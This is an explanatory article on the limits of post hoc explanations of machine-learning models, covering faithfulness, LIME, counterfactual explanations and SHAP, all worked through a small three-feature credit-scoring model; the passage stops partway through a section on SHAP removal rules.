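# Limits of local and global explanations of machine-learning models, and how to test them

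## What an explanation claims about a model

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to examples. A bank that wants to predict loan defaults, for instance, collects records of past borrowers, with facts about each borrower and whether the loan went bad. It then runs a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely match the records. The trained model is a function that takes the values of input variables, called features, and returns a number, here a predicted risk of default. Researchers usually write f for the function, x for one person's feature values and f(x) for that person's score.

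Anyone can see how the features produce the score when f is a short formula, but nobody can when f is a neural network with millions of parameters, even if every parameter is visible. One way to address this is post hoc explanation, in which an analyst runs a separate method on the trained model to produce a summary that a person can follow, such as a list of the features that mattered most or a curve of how the score changes with income. LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all work this way. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts such methods with transparency, where a person understands the mechanism of the model itself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise treats post hoc explanations as accounts of how a model behaved, not of how it works inside.

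An explanation is a summary that comes from outside the model, so it can be wrong about the model. It can be true or false regardless of how accurate the model is.

### A credit model small enough to check

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, each either 0 or 1. A is high card use, B is a recent missed payment and C is a recent late fee. The model is

predicted default risk (%) = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB

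Every applicant starts with a score of 10. High card use adds 20, a missed payment adds 10, and having both adds a further 30 on top of those amounts. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 40.

| Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) | Late fee (C) | Predicted risk (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | Refuse |

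In the lender's data, A and B are independent and each equals 1 for half of the applicants, so every row covers a quarter of them. C always equals B, as it would if the bank charged a fee for every missed payment. The formula does not contain C. The applicant whose case needs explaining has A = B = C = 1, scores 70 and is refused.

A model this small needs no post hoc explanation. It is useful here because a reader can check any claim about it against four numbers.

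### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as the typical question. Low card use would have lowered this applicant's score to 20, and a clean payment record would have lowered it to 30, so either change alone would have reversed the refusal. Removing the late fee would have left the score at 70.

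The applicant cannot learn from this how the model treats anyone else. The missed payment makes a difference of 40 points in this case, between 70 and 30. For a person with low card use, it makes a difference of only 10 points and does not affect the decision.

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all its predictions. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of asking which features are generally most important. Here, switching card use from 0 to 1 adds 35 points on average, switching the missed payment adds 25, and switching the late fee adds nothing, so card use ranks first. But these averages do not explain why the applicant scored 70. The 25 points for a missed payment is midway between 10 and 40, and the effect is not 25 for any applicant. Nobody could infer from the two averages that the lender refuses only people who have both problems.

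A global explanation in a stronger sense has no such gap, because it settles every individual case, as the formula above does. The textbook's example is a set of differential equations for an epidemic, from which a researcher can simulate any particular outbreak. Such an account is often unattainable for complex models, as the textbook acknowledges, and analysts use summaries instead. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) writes a local explanation as e(f(x)) and a global one as e(f), where e is an explanation method.

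Different people need different kinds of explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, associates global explanations mainly with developers, validators and the supervisors who expect banks to understand their models, and local explanations with individual customers.

### Model, data and world

"The late fee matters" sounds like one claim. It could be any of three, and for the small credit model they have different answers.

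The explanation is false as a claim about the model's computation. Changing C while holding A and B fixed leaves the score unchanged in every row. The test requires an applicant with a missed payment and no late fee, a combination that never occurs in the lender's records, but the formula still returns a score for that case.

The explanation is true as a claim about the statistical relations in the data. Applicants with a late fee score 45 on average and applicants without one score 20, so knowing only whether someone has paid a late fee allows a much better guess at their score.

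The remaining reading is about causes in the world, in this case whether late fees make people default. They may do so by taking money from households that are already short of it. Or a lost job may lead to both the missed payment and the default, and the fee may make no difference. Nobody can tell which is true from the formula, or from records in which the fee and the missed payment always occur together. If the bank waived the applicant's fee, the score would still be 70, but the real risk might or might not fall.

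The same split appears with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, which corresponds to C. They then divided the credit for the model's predictions in two ways. Body mass index got no credit from a calculation that breaks the links between features, but it got some from one that preserves the correlations in the data.

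Chen and colleagues argue that neither result is a mistake and that the choice between the two approaches depends on the purpose. They call the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and ran two tests to support their argument. The first test used loans from a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit each approach assigned, then set the features to their average values one at a time. The ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk much faster, because it did not prioritise features with no effect. The second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model had picked some genes out of correlated groups and dropped others. The gene result needs some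 caution as evidence about causes. The researchers built the response from the measured genes, so no unmeasured factor could mislead them, as one might in real biology.

A model can also use a feature that has no relation to the outcome. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a loan model in which age does not predict default but helps to correct other features that do. An explanation that ranks age highly would correctly describe the model's computation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that older or younger people default more. Afroogh and colleagues state that explanations, by default, concern the model and not the world. The body mass index result suggests that this needs a slight qualification, because some methods describe the data as much as the model.

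Causes are the hardest of the three to establish, and mistakes about them can be dangerous. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The computation did lower the predicted risk for asthma, and those patients did die less often in the data, but this was because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their death rate.

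*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the confusion to people using the same tools for two purposes. Auditors distrust the model and want to know what it does, including on unrealistic inputs. Scientists use a model they trust, after enough auditing, to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, but they learn only about associations unless they bring in causal assumptions from elsewhere. When a lender refuses credit, the auditor's question is the basic one, because the applicant needs to know what the lender's model did.

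### Faithful, plausible, complete, stable, comprehensible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's claim about a model is true of that model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this presupposes a definite claim, which explanations often lack. Suppose the lender gives "recent missed payment" as the reason for the refusal. If this means that the refusal depended on the missed payment, it is true, because the score would be 30 without it. But it could also mean that a missed payment is enough for a refusal, which is false, because the score is 20 when an applicant has a missed payment but low card use. Both readings are natural, and formulas for measuring faithfulness differ partly because they test different readings.

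Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating it from faithfulness, and the credit model shows why. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused you because of your recent late fee." A loan officer would find this plausible because late fees are a familiar warning sign, the applicant did pay one, and people with late fees do score higher. But the formula does not include C, so an applicant who persuaded the bank to cancel the fee and applied again would still score 70.

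Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning may be the worst case, as when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction of reoffending. They also argue that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighting would help them tell when to trust the output, but they would learn nothing about how the model arrived at it.

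An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to judge by eye. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI* that the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, and that a person looking at the result cannot tell which. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have seemed absurd to any doctor, but it would also have been very useful. Even so, researchers have relied heavily on appearances. Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method, and a third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

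Completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers the model's behaviour. Nauta and colleagues borrow from the courtroom oath to describe faithfulness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". "The missed payment raised your score" is true but far from complete, since it leaves out card use and the extra 30 points for the combination. But in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), completeness means how well an explanation of one case applies to similar cases, and Shanklin and colleagues report that some authors treat it as a synonym for faithfulness.

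Attributions give each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines completeness in a narrow technical sense, as the requirement that these numbers add up to the prediction minus a baseline, which is the score of some reference case. If the reference is the applicant with no problems, who scores 10, the contributions must add up to 60. Contributions of 20 for card use, 10 for the missed payment and 30 for the late fee meet this requirement, even though half of the total goes to the late fee, which the model does not use.

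Distinguishing completeness from faithfulness also helps answer an argument against all post hoc explanation. Afroogh and colleagues contend that a completely faithful substitute for a model would be the model itself, which would then no longer be opaque, so any real explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly start from the idea that an explanation approximates and therefore loses information, but they conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees. Their conclusion is better because losing information makes an explanation incomplete, and it becomes false only when someone applies it to cases it does not fit. "The late fee has no effect on the score" omits nearly everything about the credit model but is true of every input. The argument does have force against surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complex one,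 when an analyst presents them as the complex model's actual reasoning.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter. For example, some methods draw random samples, and a second run on the same applicant should not produce a different main reason. Nauta and colleagues also ask that similar inputs receive similar explanations, provided the model's response is nearly the same. The applicant and a person who differs only in card use have similar inputs, but one scores 70 and the other 20, so their explanations should differ. Stability alone is not evidence that an explanation is true, since a program that gave the late fee as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

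Comprehensibility is how well the recipient of an explanation understands it. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) describes this as very hard to measure and instead uses counts, such as the number of rules in a decision tree. Lipton observed that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can manage about seven rules. Making an explanation comprehensible therefore usually means leaving something out. The refused applicant will immediately understand that without the missed payment the score would have been 30 and the lender would have agreed to the loan. This explanation is true of the model, but it omits that lower card use would have worked just as well, and card use may be the only thing the applicant could still change.

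## Explaining one prediction with nearby cases: LIME and counterfactuals

An analyst can explain the small credit model by changing its features and running it again. Three yes-or-no features have only eight combinations, so the analyst can check them all, but thirty have more than a billion. LIME and counterfactual methods therefore run the model on a limited number of altered cases. LIME summarises the results in a short formula, while a counterfactual method searches for a change that reverses the decision.

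### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to need only a model's inputs and outputs, so that it could be used on any model. The idea is that a function may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still be nearly straight close to one case, much as a small patch of a curved surface looks flat. The method has five steps:

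1. Generate altered copies of the case. For a text the program removes words, for an image it greys out patches, and for a row in a table it changes the values of features.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. Fit a surrogate to the scores, usually a linear formula with few features, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most.
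5. Present the coefficients of the surrogate as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises L + Ω, where

L = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L measures how poorly the surrogate g approximates the model f. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting the number of features in the explanation. D is the distance between the original case x and the copy z. The function π is the weighting kernel, and its width σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

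LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can see that this classifier would fail elsewhere without knowing the precise coefficients, but a refused applicant, or a reviewer checking the reasons a lender gives, needs a more precise explanation.

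### One applicant, several explanations

The calculation below works out LIME exactly for the small credit model by using all eight combinations of feature values instead of a random sample. It doesn't limit the number of features in the explanation. Here, D² is the number of features whose values differ from the applicant's.

| Kernel width σ | Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) | Late fee (C) | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
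|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies weighted equally | 35 | 25 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 0 | 67.8 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 39.5 | 0 | 70.0 |

As the width shrinks further, the coefficients approach 50 for card use and 40 for the missed payment. The model and its score of 70 for the applicant are the same at every width.

The coefficients change because of the extra 30 points for having both problems. A linear surrogate has no term for the combination, so it spreads those points over the coefficients of the two individual problems. The coefficient of card use is 20 + 30p, where p is the weighted share of copies that have a missed payment. With equal weights, p is one half and the coefficient is 35. With a narrow kernel, nearly all the weight falls on copies that keep the applicant's missed payment, so p is close to 1 and the coefficient is close to 50.

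Both ends of the range are correct, but they measure different things. The values 35 and 25 are the global averages again, so a wide kernel produces a global explanation that is labelled as local. The values 50 and 40 are how much this applicant's score would fall if only one feature changed. But the narrow surrogate is inaccurate further from this applicant. For someone with neither problem, it predicts a risk of −20%, while the model predicts 10%.

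Nobody has found a principled rule for choosing the width of the neighbourhood. The standard software sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, according to *Meaningful Insights* (Visani, 2023), a thesis on explaining credit models. This gives every case the same width, but Visani argues that the right width depends on how sharply the model bends around each case. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that the default is too wide to count as local. Sarpong and Commey include the neighbourhood among the assumptions that every study should report. SHAP can also fit a linear formula to altered cases, but it doesn't need a width because it takes its weights from a rule for dividing credit among the features.

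### A feature that disappears

The credit model has an interaction, so a linear surrogate's poor fit is perhaps unsurprising. But Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that width can cause problems even when the model is linear.

Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed the version of LIME for tables. By default, it divides the values of each numerical feature, such as income, into four bins with equal shares of the data and records only whether an altered copy falls into the same bin as the original case. Each coefficient therefore reflects how predictions differ between copies inside that bin and copies outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, with a large sample, each coefficient approaches the model's slope for that feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the bin's width and position.

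A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its LIME coefficient is also close to zero. In a test on the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which used 2 of 10 features, LIME found exactly those two. But their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's slopes were equally steep. A reader would have concluded that x₁ mattered almost three times as much as x₂.

They then changed the width from 1 to 0.53, and the coefficient of x₂ vanished. At that width, the copies above and below the box balance out, so the average inside equals the average outside and x₂ appears to have no effect. A developer could choose such a width by accident, or deliberately to hide an embarrassing feature. Garreau and von Luxburg simplified LIME for their proof, for instance by omitting the penalty on large coefficients, but they expect the problem to be worse with complicated models. In *Looking Deeper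 into Tabular LIME* (2020), they analysed the default software, which also ignores unused features but can produce misleading explanations for models that divide the input space into regions, such as decision trees.

### Poor fit where it matters

A surrogate can be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. With equal weights, the surrogate for the credit model gives the applicant a score of 62.5 instead of 70. It is off by 7.5 points on every combination, but it still reproduces 89% of the variation in the model's scores (R² = 0.89), which many analysts would consider a good fit.

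Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how an overall score can hide a surrogate's errors near the explained case. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 cases on the boundary between the classes, and fitted a surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the explained case. Compared with always guessing the average, the surrogates had about 74% less error overall but only 26% less nearby. Only about 4% of the altered cases were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. Burger did not use LIME's closeness weights in this experiment, so the figures do not measure LIME itself, but they are a good reason to test any surrogate close to the case as well as across the neighbourhood.

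Ribeiro and colleagues warned that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the model there and showing the user the result. An explanation without this estimate omits information that its makers could easily have provided.

### Runs that disagree

With more than a handful of features, LIME has to use a random sample of altered copies of the case, and a second run draws a different sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this sampling noise because copies far from the original case get little weight. Later work suggests that the weighting can make the noise worse, since a narrow kernel leaves few copies with much weight.

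*GLIME* (2023) proves how many samples are enough for the coefficients to settle within a chosen margin. Apart from a smaller logarithmic factor, the number grows in proportion to d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ × exp(4/σ²), where d is the number of features and σ is the kernel width. Each added feature multiplies it by more than 16, and halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. This is an upper limit, and LIME may well settle with far fewer samples, but it explains why analysts cannot simply choose a very narrow kernel.

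Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two stability indices, both computed by running LIME repeatedly on the same case. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap between runs. Both indices range from 0 to 100%.

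They tried the indices on 56,311 loan applications pooled from Italian financial institutions, of which about 3% had gone bad. The model was a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up many small decision trees. They ran LIME ten times on one good payer, with seven features in each explanation. Visani's thesis gives the results for two settings:

| Kernel width | Ridge penalty | Variables index | Coefficients index |
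|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 89.44% | 92.7% |
| 1.3 | 0.001 | 14.17% | 57.46% |

In the unstable setting, two explanations of the same decision shared on average only one feature out of seven. A bank that ran LIME only once would not have seen this disagreement.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of kernel width, because the ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, changed too. Visani's further experiments on other datasets kept the remaining settings fixed, and wider kernels generally gave more stable results there too. When the kernel is narrow, the weights are so small that the software's default penalty dominates the calculation and pushes the coefficients towards zero. On the credit model, a user who narrowed the kernel with the penalty switched on would not get the theoretical values of 50 and 40. Visani recommends removing the penalty.

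LIME works less well when a model has many features. When Visani and colleagues applied it to a credit model with 100 features, it gave almost all of them small, similar importance scores. With so many dimensions, every altered case is far from the original and at nearly the same distance, so distance no longer separates nearby cases from distant ones.

Visani found that widening the kernel raises stability but worsens the local fit, so it would be a mistake to maximise stability. The equal-weight surrogate above is perfectly stable because it uses every combination, but it still misstates what either change would do for the applicant. In *OptiLIME* (2020), the analyst sets a minimum R² and the method searches for the widest kernel that meets it. This is sensible, but choosing the minimum still takes judgement and, as in the credit model, a high R² can coexist with coefficients that are wrong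 for the case.

### Altered cases that cannot exist

For tabular data, LIME usually changes each feature independently of the others. Four of the eight combinations in the calculation have a late fee without a missed payment, or the reverse, which never happens in the lender's data. The credit formula still works for these combinations, but a model trained on data would have had no such examples in training. Its scores for them may be arbitrary, and LIME would still fit the surrogate to those scores.

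Burger counted how often this sort of sampling produces impossible values, using US census records of age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. When Burger added independent random noise to real records, 72.86% of the results broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.20%. This is probably because most people have no capital gains or losses. Symmetrical noise then makes each of the two values negative about half the time, and leaves both non-negative only about a quarter of the time.

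Restricting LIME to realistic cases also causes a problem. If the calculation for the credit model uses only the four combinations that occur, B and C are always identical and no regression can separate their effects. A light ridge penalty would then assign 12.5 of the 25 points to the missed payment and 12.5 to the late fee, which the model does not use. LIME needs the unrealistic cases to detect that the late fee has no effect, so whether to keep them depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

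The surrogate's fit does not settle the choice. Burger varied the sampling procedure for 250 people in the census data while keeping the model fixed. The coefficients changed, but the surrogate's error on fresh cases did not change nearly as much, so several different explanations can pass the same test of fit.

### What the variants repair

Knab, Marton and colleagues reviewed more than 40 variants of LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). They sorted LIME's problems into five kinds: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Most variants change either the way LIME generates cases or the surrogate it fits.

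Changes to the sampling mainly help with locality and stability. GLIME draws cases close to the original instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them almost no weight. DLIME uses existing records, so repeated runs agree. Visani points out that DLIME fails where records are sparse, because a small neighbourhood contains too few people to fit a formula and a large one is no longer local. This affects unusual applicants, who may need an explanation most.

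Changing the surrogate helps with fit. Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME samples locally and replaces LIME's linear formula with one made of connected straight segments. Across five datasets, including one on credit, and three types of model, its average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier variant that samples locally but keeps a linear surrogate, had already reduced error by 47%, so much of the gain seems to come from better sampling. *SymTorch* (2026) tested a variant that can capture more complex relationships and reports much better local fit than LIME on eight datasets, but it tested only five cases in each. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a tree and scores the result on stability as well as fit.

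A more flexible surrogate is harder to read. Adding a term for the combination of A and B would make the surrogate for the credit model fit perfectly at every width, because the two would be identical. But no single number would then measure how much card use mattered. If the program compresses the surrogate into one number per feature, as HF-LIME can, the list that the user sees may not fit as well as the full surrogate.

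It is also hard to tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many papers compared their method only with the original LIME. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists these limitations of LIME: ignored dependence between features, the choice of width, and results that vary between runs. The variants give an analyst better tools for a stated purpose, but someone still has to decide what counts as nearby.

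### Counterfactuals

LIME's coefficients leave out the lender's limit of 40, so an applicant cannot tell from them whether a change would be enough to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would be enough, by describing an altered case, as close as possible to the real one, that receives a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have received it with an income of £45,000.

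Their method searches for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score is y′, and the program raises λ until the model's score for x′ is close enough to y′. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which makes changes in income and age comparable. Using a sum also favours answers that alter only a few features.

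Counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME because they don't rely on a surrogate model. A counterfactual makes only a narrow claim, but anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the altered case and seeing whether the decision changes.

For the refused applicant, the search finds the two familiar answers, low card use (score 20) and a clean payment record (score 30), at the same distance. Low card use is more realistic, because it is commonly combined with a missed payment and a late fee in the lender's data. The other counterfactual changes B and leaves C at 1, which produces a clean payment record with a late fee, a combination that never occurs. The nearest real applicants with a clean record also have no late fee, so matching them takes two changes instead of one. The credit formula gives 30 with or without the fee, but a trained model might not.

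With more features there may be dozens of counterfactuals, and the distance measure determines which comes first. Analysts who disagree about whether a missed payment is a bigger change than high card use will get different answers. A lender could also pick the answer that is least awkward for itself. Wachter and colleagues favoured giving the applicant several different counterfactuals, which reduces this problem, but a long list is harder to use.

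A counterfactual's usefulness depends on its purpose. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or act to get a different one. The counterfactual about card use is better advice, because the applicant can only wait for the missed payment to stop counting as recent. But if the bank wrongly recorded an on-time payment as missed, the counterfactual about that payment identifies the error to dispute. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" is useless as advice but could be strong evidence in a discrimination case. A program that searches only for changes people can make would never show it to them.

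Advice also has to take account of how features affect one another. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) give the example of an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. The bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. If only one feature changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people in this population save 30% of what they earn. A $10,000 raise would then add $3,000 to the applicant's savings, which would be enough to qualify without the full $25,000 raise. The ordinary counterfactual describes the model correctly but overstates what the applicant has to do. It could also understate what someone has to do if changing one feature made another worse.

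To correct for this, the analyst needs to know which features cause which, and by how much. The analyst cannot learn this from the lender's records alone, for the same reason that those records could not show whether late fees cause defaults. Karimi and colleagues' approach is therefore right in principle but only as reliable as its causal assumptions. When those assumptions are weak, a lender can at least avoid presenting a statement about the model as a plan of action.

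Finally, a counterfactual holds only for the model that produced it. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying down the card, and meanwhile the lender retrains the model on new data and gets 10 + 20A + 35B. If the missed payment still counts as recent, the applicant now scores 45 and the lender refuses again, even though the explanation was correct when given and the applicant did what it implied. When features vary continuously, searching for the smallest change makes such a refusal more likely, because the search tends to stop just past the limit, where a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision. The lender could recommend a larger change, which would leave a margin but demand more of the applicant, or promise to honour the original terms for a fixed period.

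## Dividing a prediction among its inputs: SHAP

A counterfactual gives the refused applicant one change that would be enough to get the loan, but it doesn't show how much of the score of 70 came from card use and how much from the missed payment. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature a number of points, which add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a starting value. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that found SHAP to be among the explanation methods UK financial firms use most.

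### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a rule for sharing money. Suppose Ann earns 20 when she works alone and Ben earns 10, but together they earn 60. Carl adds nothing to any team. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing such a total by imagining that the partners arrive one at a time, in random order, and each collects the amount they add to the total. If Ann arrives before Ben, she collects 20 and he collects 40. If she arrives after him, she collects 50 and he collects 10. Carl always collects 0. Each partner's Shapley value is their average over all orders, which is 35 for Ann, 25 for Ben and 0 for Carl.

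In general, if v(S) is what a set S of players earns and there are n players, the value for player i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member, and 1/3 when S contains both other players. The second bracket is what i adds to S.

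Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions, which mathematicians call axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same to every set get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are played and the earnings combined, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the two games.

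The partners' case shows how the axioms allow only one answer. Their earnings consist of 20 that comes in whenever Ann works, 10 that comes in whenever Ben works, and a bonus of 30 that comes in only when both work. Efficiency and the dummy axiom give the 20 to Ann and the 10 to Ben. Symmetry splits the bonus into 15 each, and additivity makes the totals 35 for Ann and 25 for Ben. The general proof, set out by Sarpong and Commey, breaks every game into pieces like these.

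Additivity is the axiom people dispute most. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy.

### Three ways to remove a feature

To apply Shapley's rule to a model, an analyst treats the features as players and the score as their earnings. But a credit model cannot run with card use left blank, so the analyst also needs a method for removing features, which defines the value v(S) when only the features in S are known. Shapley's axioms do not provide this method, because his proof takes v as given.

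The single-reference rule fills in the absent features from one chosen case, such as an applicant with no problems. The marginal rule fills them in from each person in a background dataset in turn and averages the resulting scores. The conditional rule averages the scores only of people who share the applicant's known values. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". In symbols, with x for the applicant, r for the reference and X for a person drawn from the data:

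- single reference: v(S) = f(x for features in S, r for the rest)
- marginal: v(S) = average of f(x for features in S, X for the rest)
- conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over people whose values match x on S

Lundberg and Lee's paper uses all three. It defines SHAP with the conditional rule, which is hard to compute. It then approximates that rule with the marginal rule by assuming that features are independent, and simplifies this to a single average case by assuming that the model is linear. The marginal and conditional rules agree when features are independent, but features in credit data rarely are.

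Lundberg and Lee also argued that SHAP is the only method of its kind with three desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the proof, which treats symmetry as redundant. For example, a method that always adds features in the same fixed order has all three properties, but if the score is the product of three features that all equal 1, it gives all the credit to the last one added. Requiring symmetry as well closes the gap. Their other objection is harder to answer, because the proof gives one result for each v, and different removal rules give different v.

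### The applicant's score under each rule

The table gives v for every set of known features. The first rule uses the applicant with no problems as its reference, and the other two use all the lender's applicants, whose average score is 32.5.

| Known features | Single reference | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| A | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 32.5 | 45 |
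| A, B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A, C | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| B, C | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| A, B, C | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ in two rows, the one for C alone and the one for A and C together. Because C always equals B, under the conditional rule we can infer from a late fee that the person also missed a payment. The marginal rule does not use this link, and the formula does not use C, so knowing about the fee makes no difference.

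| Rule | Starting value | Card use (A) | Missed payment (B) | Late fee (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | 10 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Marginal | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 0 |
| Conditional | 32.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The first row repeats the case of Ann, Ben and Carl. In the second row, card use adds 17.5 points if it comes before the missed payment (50 − 32.5) and 25 if it comes after (70 − 45), which averages 21.25. The missed payment adds 12.5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, which averages 16.25.

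In the third row, the late fee adds 12.5 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 20 when it comes second after card use, which happens in a sixth. It adds nothing once the missed payment is known. Its average is therefore 12.5/3 + 20/6 = 7.5, and the same calculation gives 7.5 for the missed payment. Card use adds 17.5 when it comes first and 25 otherwise, for an average of 22.5.

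Every row adds up correctly to 70. But a lender could report that the late fee contributed nothing, or as much as the missed payment, and in both cases say the figures came from SHAP.

The extra 30 points for having both problems do not appear separately in the results because, with the single reference, 15 of them went to each feature. Suppose another lender uses the model 10 + 35A + 25B, which has no interaction. It gives the same applicant the same score of 70, the same starting value of 10 and the same contributions of 35, 25 and 0, so the SHAP values cannot show which model a lender uses. With a clean payment record, the applicant would score 30 under the original model and get the loan, but would score 45 under the second model and still be refused.

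Some extensions also give each pair of features a number. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, would report 20 for card use, 10 for the missed payment and 30 for the pair. This describes the credit model much better, but a model with 30 features has 435 pairs to report.

### Model or data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the most direct case for the marginal rule. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output regardless of how the real characteristics affect each other, so an analyst doesn't need to know, for example, whether missed payments lead to late fees. To find the effect of one number, the analyst should set it and let the others vary as they normally would, which is what the marginal rule computes.

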